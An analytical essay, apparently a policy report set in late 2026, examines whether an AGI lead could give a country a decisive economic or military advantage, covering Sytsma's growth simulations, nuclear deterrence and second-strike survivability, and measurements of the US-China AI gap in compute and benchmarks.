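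An intelligence explosion also opened the gap faster. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that a hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to emerge with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases took about three years.

### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies for the follower to adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules.

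Without an intelligence explosion, denial prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 30% of cases at its weakest and 93% at its strongest, while containment prevented it in only 10 to 19%. With an intelligence explosion, containment hardly ever prevented the gap. Even the strongest version of denial did so in less than 12% of cases, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by a little over a year on average.

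Part of this difference comes from how Sytsma set up the test. The strongest denial policy lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values of λx in the simulations go up to 0.50. Most of the intelligence explosions were therefore too strong for the policy to stop. A policy that damaged the leader's research more, such as repeated sabotage, might have done better. The results for cases without an explosion are also uncertain, because they come from only about 80 runs.

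Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. This is partly true of intelligence explosions, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early enough. But without an explosion, strength mattered a great deal. After the income gap had reached fivefold, strong denial still worked 93% of the time, while weak denial worked only 30% of the time.

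The follower may also be unable to carry out the stronger policy. To deny the leader chips, the follower or its allies would need to control the leader's suppliers, at a time when the follower's income was only a fifth of the leader's. The model also assumes that the policy stays in force and that the leader does not retaliate. Even so, the results give a follower that expects an intelligence explosion a reason to act early, when it is least certain that one is coming.

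### Why the shares are not forecasts

About half of Sytsma's 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold gap, but that share depends on the range assumed for λx, so it does not mean that AGI has an even chance of producing such a gap. The simulations draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap is self-reinforcing by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs, or around 2,500. Of these, 1,942 (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so.

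The result therefore depends mostly on how likely an intelligence explosion is. Someone who put that probability at 20%, and otherwise accepted the simulations, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20% instead of 51%. The model provides little basis for choosing that probability. Sytsma says that the simulations are not forecasts and that many of the ranges are speculative.

The upper limit of 0.50 is particularly doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the effective computing power gained from better AI software doubles about every six months, and assumes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress affects the quality of a country's technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage over the follower. Multiplying these together gives about 0.5.

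But this calculation measures how fast the leader would pull away in a year, whereas λx measures how much an existing lead adds to its own growth. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a λx of 0.5, a smaller lead would grow more slowly at first than Sytsma's estimate implies, and a larger one would grow much faster.

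Keeping λx fixed for 20 years makes the problem worse. Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratio between the two countries grows faster and faster when λx is positive. If λx stays at 0.5, a 10% lead in technology becomes a lead of more than a million to one within ten years, even without any contribution from deployment. Something would surely slow this growth before then. New ideas might become harder to find, or a large gap might make copying more rewarding. Sytsma accepts that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would level off, though possibly at a very high level.

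The assumptions about deployment also favour a widening gap. Sytsma lets β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence about their size, while the estimates of how quickly gaps close come from the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build factories. On average, βρ is about seven times as large as λxλz when λx is negative. With a narrower range for β and ρ, the economies might have converged in many more runs.

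### Human bottlenecks and missing trade

In Sytsma's main model, AI can replace people in all physical and cognitive work. If some jobs still needed people, each addition of AI would eventually raise output by less. Sytsma finds in an appendix that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible in this case, because AI's contribution to the labour supply becomes dominant once there is enough AI.

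An AGI leader's advantage in deployment would add much more to its income if AI and people are fairly easy to substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, the supply of human workers limits output however many AI agents there are, much as extra architects cannot build more houses without builders. A leader without capable robots might be in that position for some time.

Trade is also largely missing from the model. Technology can spread from the leader to the follower, but Sytsma does not model how, and neither country buys the other's goods or AI services. Davidson's German factories show why this matters. Selling AGI services abroad would give the leader more money for hardware, but it would also help other countries build robots and learn to make their own technology. Buying cheap AI services might make a follower richer but weaken its reasons to develop its own AI. Without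 trade in the model, it is hard to say whether a leader would do better to sell AGI services or keep them at home.

The slow-capital version assumes that both countries save the same share of their income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster by saving more or ignoring environmental rules, which could shift power away from democracies. China might then narrow an American lead by investing more, or extend its own lead faster if it got AGI first.

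Sytsma also assumes that the leader's AI works reliably and stays under control. In the model, a country that deployed AI more slowly because it feared losing control would look the same as one that was bad at deployment. The model leaves open whether a country with a hundred times its rival's income could make that rival obey.

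## Whether an AGI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

North Korea has 7% of the United States' population and less than 1% of its income, but the United States still cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country that weak would have needed a strong ally to hold off a determined great power, but now a few nuclear weapons may be enough if an attacker cannot be sure of destroying them. A state with AGI would face the same obstacle with China or Russia, however rich it became, unless AGI could also protect it from their nuclear weapons.

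### What surviving weapons prevent

James Fearon uses the North Korean example in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. To deter a nuclear attack, the state also needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing one.

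Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a serious conflict between two nuclear-armed states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a strong one. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

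Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar point about Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, but the United States has little leverage over anything Russia considers vital. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

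Anyone who expects AGI to bring world domination has to explain how it would defeat nuclear weapons, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that a state with a large enough lead would develop new "wonder weapons". LawAI imagines such a state sending "100 million Alan Turings" against a rival's cyber defences.

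Fearon objects that if AGI can do anything physics allows, no policy could protect against it and there is little left to discuss. A more useful question is what an attacker would have to achieve. Lalwani describes three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons, disable the networks that would order and coordinate their use, or intercept whatever it launches. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in some detail that a state with a large AI lead could combine these methods.

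### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound arrives distorted and mixed with other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy thinks AI would be most likely to help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones. But covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of drones, and some sensors would have to go in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam the sensors, or mislead them by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that states could keep missile submarines in large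 lakes.

The United States had advantages over Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War but did not attack. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that a new missile might, on generous assumptions, be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

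A faster advance might leave less time to respond. The United States began building its Columbia class of missile submarines in 2020. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the country plans to finish the first in 2031 and keep the class in service until late in the century. OpenAI imagines that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of the 12 submarines began its first patrol, undersea sensing would already be fifty years past the level originally expected when the class retired.

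Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which crews can move often and hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. Radar satellites and drones could make the trucks easier to find, particularly if AI searched the images, while decoys and more tunnels would make them harder to find. Pimpale points out that both countries keep most of these trucks in known garrisons in peacetime, so their mobility protects them only if they leave before an attack. A government that feared a sudden attack could keep more trucks moving, but this would cost more and might look like preparation for war.

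### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker might try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of destroying them. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a rival's warning systems outright, but thinks it might delay or confuse them. States can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, keep several means of communication, and use printed codes as a backup. Fearon expects any disruption to command networks to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have prepared to retaliate after losing their leaders. By most accounts, the Soviet "dead hand" system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not answer.

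Missile defence has usually failed on cost. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a rival can overwhelm the defence for a tenth of its cost. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop one North Korean missile reliably. The United States could not know where the launch would come from, so it would have to spread the interceptors around the planet.

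A rival can counter missile defences by adding decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or by delivering its weapons some other way. Concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that even a perfect missile defence could not stop.

### How effective a strike would have to be

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30, enough to destroy many American cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, also argues that a strike that destroyed 95% of the warheads would not change the stakes.

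Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired them all at 30 separate warheads with no decoys, about ten warheads would get through. Better defences would reduce that number considerably. The table assumes that China could launch every surviving warhead and that each had the same independent chance of getting through.

| Share of 600 warheads destroyed | Warheads left | Chance that at least one gets through a 90% effective defence | Chance that at least one gets through a 99% effective defence |
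|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 95% | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 99% | 6 | 47% | 6% |

A strike and a missile defence that are each inadequate alone could therefore be much more dangerous together. But failures would probably not be independent. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could leave far more than 5% of some arsenals intact. If a defence misidentified one type of decoy, it might fail against every missile that carried it. On the other hand, a surviving warhead would be useless if China had no working missile to carry it.

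*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a first strike is worth attempting, which is when the value of winning exceeds

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the loss incurred by attempting it. In the table's middle row, a 99% effective defence makes π equal to 0.74. If I is zero, the attacker would have to value winning at more than 35% of D for the strike to be worthwhile. If the strike destroyed 99% of the warheads, the threshold would fall to about 6%. The paper uses the formula to contrast nuclear war with an AGI race, in which it assumes the losing side cannot retaliate at all. The paper's pessimistic view of that race is much less justified if nuclear retaliation remains possible.

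### Fearon's case that nobody could trust the plan

A government would need to know π to use this formula, and Fearon doubts that AGI could estimate it. A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as intended at nearly the same moment. Operators of an air traffic system, which is also complicated, can learn from its failures because it runs every day, but a disarming strike would happen only once. AGI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on assumptions about the rival's forces that nobody could check by rehearsing the complete attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and most leaders would want to know the basis for that assurance.

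An attacker could test only parts of the plan in advance. The US Navy knew it could track Soviet submarines well because it had done so for years. But it could not learn from experience whether it could destroy them all at once or how Soviet commanders would react.

Fearon's other main argument is that the defender can respond cheaply, even without AGI, by building decoys, moving weapons, disconnecting its computers and making unpredictable choices. No AGI could predict which route a commander would choose by tossing a coin in private, because it would not have the necessary information. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that some problems in combining sensor data may be too hard for any computer. Fearon admits to having no answer if AGI could control people's minds, but considers that fanciful.

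Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees in an essay for Perry World House that it is almost impossible to imagine a rational leader choosing a disarming strike. He reasons that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and that one successful retaliatory attack could be intolerable. These arguments apply best to a rival that has time to notice new dangers and respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a very fast AI takeoff could open temporary windows of vulnerability.

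### Pimpale's case that the leader could build faster

Pimpale thinks a counterforce strike, meaning an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, has been impractical mainly because it is expensive. Pimpale's scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and needs neither superintelligence nor capable robots. In it, AI does most of the engineering, test analysis, paperwork and project management for new weapons, so one country can build satellites, drones and interceptors far more cheaply than its rival. If an interceptor costs $100,000 and a missile still costs $1 million, that country can build more interceptors than its rival can build missiles. Pimpale thinks a superpower might then be able to afford about 100,000 interceptors in space.

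The leading state could also improve its designs faster than its rival could respond. Pimpale estimates that it might achieve nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable retaliation, two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. It might never need to attack, because the rival might give in if the advantage were obvious, although revealing the advantage would also give the rival time to prepare. More accurate weapons could reduce the expected deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken political leaders' moral objections to launching one.

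Pimpale supports the cost argument with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22%. Most of this is office work that AI might do. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, even though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

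These figures do not establish the savings Pimpale needs. The companies spend the remaining 31 to 51% on producing and launching rockets, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold even if everything else became free. Suppliers' prices and the cost of engineering within production might also fall, and Pimpale expects larger savings in the defence industry. But the article forecasts a tenfold fall in military costs, while its interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. That is much better than today, but a rival could still compete by spending as much as the leader.

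Pimpale accepts that the need for experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up research. Construction would also take time. The Trump administration estimated that its proposed Golden Dome missile defence would take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes as optimistic. In the meantime, a rival could add warheads, or attack the project before it was finished, for the reasons that bargaining models of preventive war describe.

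### Time, cost and the acceptable risk

Fearon and Pimpale agree on many of the possible countermeasures but disagree about which side could sustain them. Fearon thinks a technically backward defender can create problems more cheaply than an advanced attacker can solve them. Pimpale thinks AI would reverse this advantage. Decoys and tunnels support Fearon's view, since they are simple to make and can cause an attacker to waste expensive sensors or weapons. But a defender that needed a new class of submarine might fall behind, because developing one takes a decade or more.

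The length of the AI lead matters just as much. If the leader needs three years to build its weapons and the rival gets comparable AI after one, the rival has two years to protect its own forces with the cheap engineering that AI provides. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that AI could be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind. To become dominant, the leader therefore has to stay well ahead throughout Pimpale's two to five years.

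China is a much harder target than Russia. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and less varied ways of delivering them. The essay predicts that nuclear weapons will mainly give such countries time, which will not help them much unless they can use it to develop or obtain better AI.

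How much risk a leader would accept is harder to predict. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most leaders would want near-certainty before attempting a strike, and American restraint in the 1940s is some evidence for that. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and argue that it might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The essay's author adds in a comment that a government whose economy no longer needed human workers might care less about losing its citizens. That would weaken deterrence even if weapons did not improve.

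On present evidence, Fearon's conclusion seems right for the United States and China if the follower is only about a year behind in AI. It is much less certain for a monopoly lasting five years, particularly if the other state had no AI industry and a small arsenal.

### Why fear could be dangerous even if a strike would fail

Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other may strike first. Better submarine detection could contribute to such a crisis even if it did not make a successful strike possible. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that better detection could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

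A worried government could put more submarines to sea or spread its missile trucks out. Either would make its weapons more likely to survive and give it less reason to fire them early. It might instead adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors indicate an incoming attack but before any warhead has landed. This would protect missiles in silos but leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. It might also give local commanders authority to launch, in case an attack killed the country's leaders.

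In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to make that judgement, or that a government might remove the officer. Developers would have to train such a system largely on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. War on the Rocks adds that hackers might try to use automated launch systems to start a war between their enemies.

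None of this is inevitable, because military leaders want systems that work and political leaders usually want to keep control over nuclear weapons. But according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, states are likely to take greater risks with AI the less confidence they have in their second strike. If the state leading in AGI boasted that it could soon disarm its rivals, it might therefore make an accidental war more likely, even if the boast were false.

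### Coercion below the nuclear threshold

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument protects them only if a nuclear power is willing to defend them. American allies such as Japan and Germany rely on the United States for that. If the United States held the AGI monopoly, it would be both their protector and the state most able to coerce them. If China held it, they would have to ask whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend them against a rival with much better conventional forces.

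AGI might help an attacker win conventional wars through better targeting, cyberattacks and swarms of drones. Fearon compares this with Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But Fearon guesses that defenders would gain more once several countries had AGI, because attacking forces have to cross open ground. Weisiger doubts that military victory would bring lasting political control, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

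Nuclear powers would still be vulnerable to pressure on matters they did not consider worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a country with an AGI lead making many small demands, none of which justifies retaliation. The United States, for example, might build overwhelming conventional forces near Taiwan while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war would be unwinnable. It might also slow China's industry with deniable cyberattacks. This strategy would be dangerous because neither government would know in advance which demand would provoke retaliation. AI could help the leading country predict or manipulate its rival's decisions, but the rival's AI advisers might expose the manipulation.

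The leader could also outgrow its rivals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which self-replicating factories in the United States and China make Russia's oil and conventional forces nearly irrelevant, leaving nuclear weapons as Russia's only remaining source of influence. Those weapons would be of little use in a dispute over trade or access to AI, just as North Korea's may deter an invasion but cannot make China sell it food.

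## How large the American AI lead is and how fast it erodes

Pimpale's route to nuclear primacy requires an AI lead that lasts two to five years. In December 2026 the United States is probably less than a year ahead of China. It does not have a monopoly, because Chinese companies have the same kind of systems. The American lead looks very large when measured in chips but much smaller in test scores.

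### Shares of computing power

Researchers usually count AI hardware in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this number is a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Peak speed ignores the memory, networking and software that determine how much of it a company can use. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between the United States and China is large.

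Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Other American companies own some too, so the American share is probably higher, although some American-owned chips are in other countries. The figure measures ownership, not use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on.

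*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power Horinger's buildings could use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They put Horinger's computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

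Horinger reached this size in August 2026, two years after a Google site held the world record with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has doubled every seven months since then, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record kept doubling at that rate, Horinger would then have about 2% of the largest site's capacity.

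Single sites are a poor guide to a whole country, though. The table sets Horinger beside two larger sources of Chinese compute.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 |
| All the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 |
| Foreign computing power available to China remotely in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |

The second row is the 907,000 chips in Epoch AI's sales estimate multiplied by their rated speed of 0.76 H100s each. The third comes from a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), which forecasts that the figure will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies also use smuggled chips, and trade data suggest that about $3 billion worth went through Malaysia (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). China therefore has far more compute than Horinger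 suggests, but much of it depends on foreign suppliers.

Huawei could not easily replace those suppliers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Huawei's shortage of fast memory should ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, cancelling much of Huawei's gain.

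### The gap between models in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of model capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, whereas one might expect a lag of years based on compute alone.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results by a different method. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and uses the gap between them to calculate the model's chance of solving the task. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. An eight-month lag can make a big difference in practice, because 400 points on this scale multiply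 the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, and that it undermined the common belief that China was six to 12 months behind.

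Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how quickly such a gap can open and close. In late October, *Chinese AI Hot on America's Heels* (Park, 2026) reported that the model was three points behind the best American model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By early December it trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released better models in the meantime, but the two figures may also come from different versions of the index.

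| Chinese model | Source | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, all tasks | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | CAISI | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | EconoTimes | 3 months behind one American model |

### What the tests miss

Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both got more than 95% on three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train on private tests or report only those on which their models do well. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

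Kimi K3 has a similarly uneven record. In July, the British and American institutes reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. Those American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not have seen the full difference.

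A small percentage gap can also understate the American lead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7%. On a scale where all good models score alike, that difference may represent months of work.

The largest omission from public comparisons is models that outsiders cannot test. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model stronger than the one it was selling. If American companies typically held a model back for three months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a seven-month gap between public models would mean a ten-month gap between the best models each side had built. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have had more reason to release quickly to win customers.

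The American companies are also close to each other. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI just ahead of Google's. The country's lead therefore does not depend on any one company, but a spy who wants American methods can target whichever of the three protects them worst.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee concluded in a joint report (2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees wanted tougher policies on China, and their conclusion doesn't show how far Chinese companies would have got without distillation. But distillation would help to explain why companies with so little compute are only months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier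 US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. If that is right, distillation works best for skills that are available to every customer, and an AGI monopolist could block it by refusing to sell access.

Published research is becoming less useful to labs trying to catch up. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code or the size of their models and datasets. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open-source. Knowledge still spreads when researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and sometimes other labs only need to know that a method works, as with the graph OpenAI published for o1.

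Theft of model weights would close the gap fastest, but it has the least public evidence of any channel. A government that had stolen a frontier model would gain little by announcing it, and could use the model for its own research while its companies' public products still looked months behind. Published measurements of the gap therefore cannot rule out theft.

Open-weight models mostly help countries other than the two leaders. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and many of them are Chinese. American companies use them too. AP (2026) reported in July that cheap Chinese models were winning customers in the United States, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that they were already widely used there. If a Chinese company got AGI a few months after an American one and released its weights,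 other countries could catch up at the same time as China.

Falling prices also limit how long a leader can be the only one able to afford a particular capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs 25 times what a follower can afford today would become affordable in about 15 months. Falling prices do not reduce the lead itself, because the leader's costs fall as well.

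Several of these routes became harder to use in November 2026. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the American government and AI companies acted together that month against smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, and suggests that a lead of three to six months could become nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. Too little time has passed to test these predictions. Chinese chips will not fill the gap immediately. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed global sales of its AI chips because it cannot make enough for China.

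### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Sytsma's hundredfold gaps mostly depend on AI speeding up AI research, and there is now some evidence that it does.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and completing half of them doesn't amount to doing half of the research, since the slowest part may be choosing an experiment or waiting for its result.

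AI agents that help researchers use a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A Chinese laboratory with equally good agents but far fewer chips could not run as many of them for its researchers, so the gap in chips may matter more for research than for any single model.

Progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, has also sped up. It is usually measured by loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR used figures OpenAI had just published for its own models to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. The data cover only one company and one kind of text, OpenAI's own code, and they do not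 show the cause. AI researchers may have found better methods with AI's help, which Sytsma's feedback requires, or OpenAI may have found a few good ideas that it will not find again.

The United States also leads in AI investment. The Next Web puts American private investment at $285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China. This ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the Chinese government's support for its AI companies.

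### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is not large for a big data centre. Epoch AI rates China's Horinger data centre at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At a fifth of that speed, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, provided its chips could all work on the same training run. So China already has enough hardware to train a model of that size, though it may lack the training methods.

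Kaplan's account implies that a leak of key methods would threaten a monopoly, because a rival could make up for a huge shortage of chips by learning a few of them. Those methods might fit in a short document or one engineer's memory.

If the recipe stays secret, the same account supports the opposite conclusion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company with seven months of secret progress could match its rival's results with 2.8 times less compute, an advantage that satellites could not detect. If AI tripled the rate of progress, the factor would be about 23, nearly as large as the gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

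Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a good method takes thousands of experiments, but using it may take only one training run. A country short of chips can therefore do well while it learns methods from others, but would struggle to develop its own if it could no longer do so. How long the American lead lasts depends more on the secrecy of American methods than on the size of Colossus 2.

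### Who uses AI

If Ding is right that national power comes from spreading a technology, these comparisons of models are incomplete because they don't measure adoption. The United States is less clearly ahead there. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 64%.

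Such surveys count how many people try AI rather than how much work it does for them. The AI Index figure cited in Fudan University's summary, that 88% of organisations use AI, has the same weakness, because a firm with one chatbot counts as much as a firm that has automated its accounts. Intensive use needs chips, and the United States has far more of them. According to Stewart, Epoch AI estimates that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be working if they ran on cheap models, and American companies would own most of the hardware to run them.

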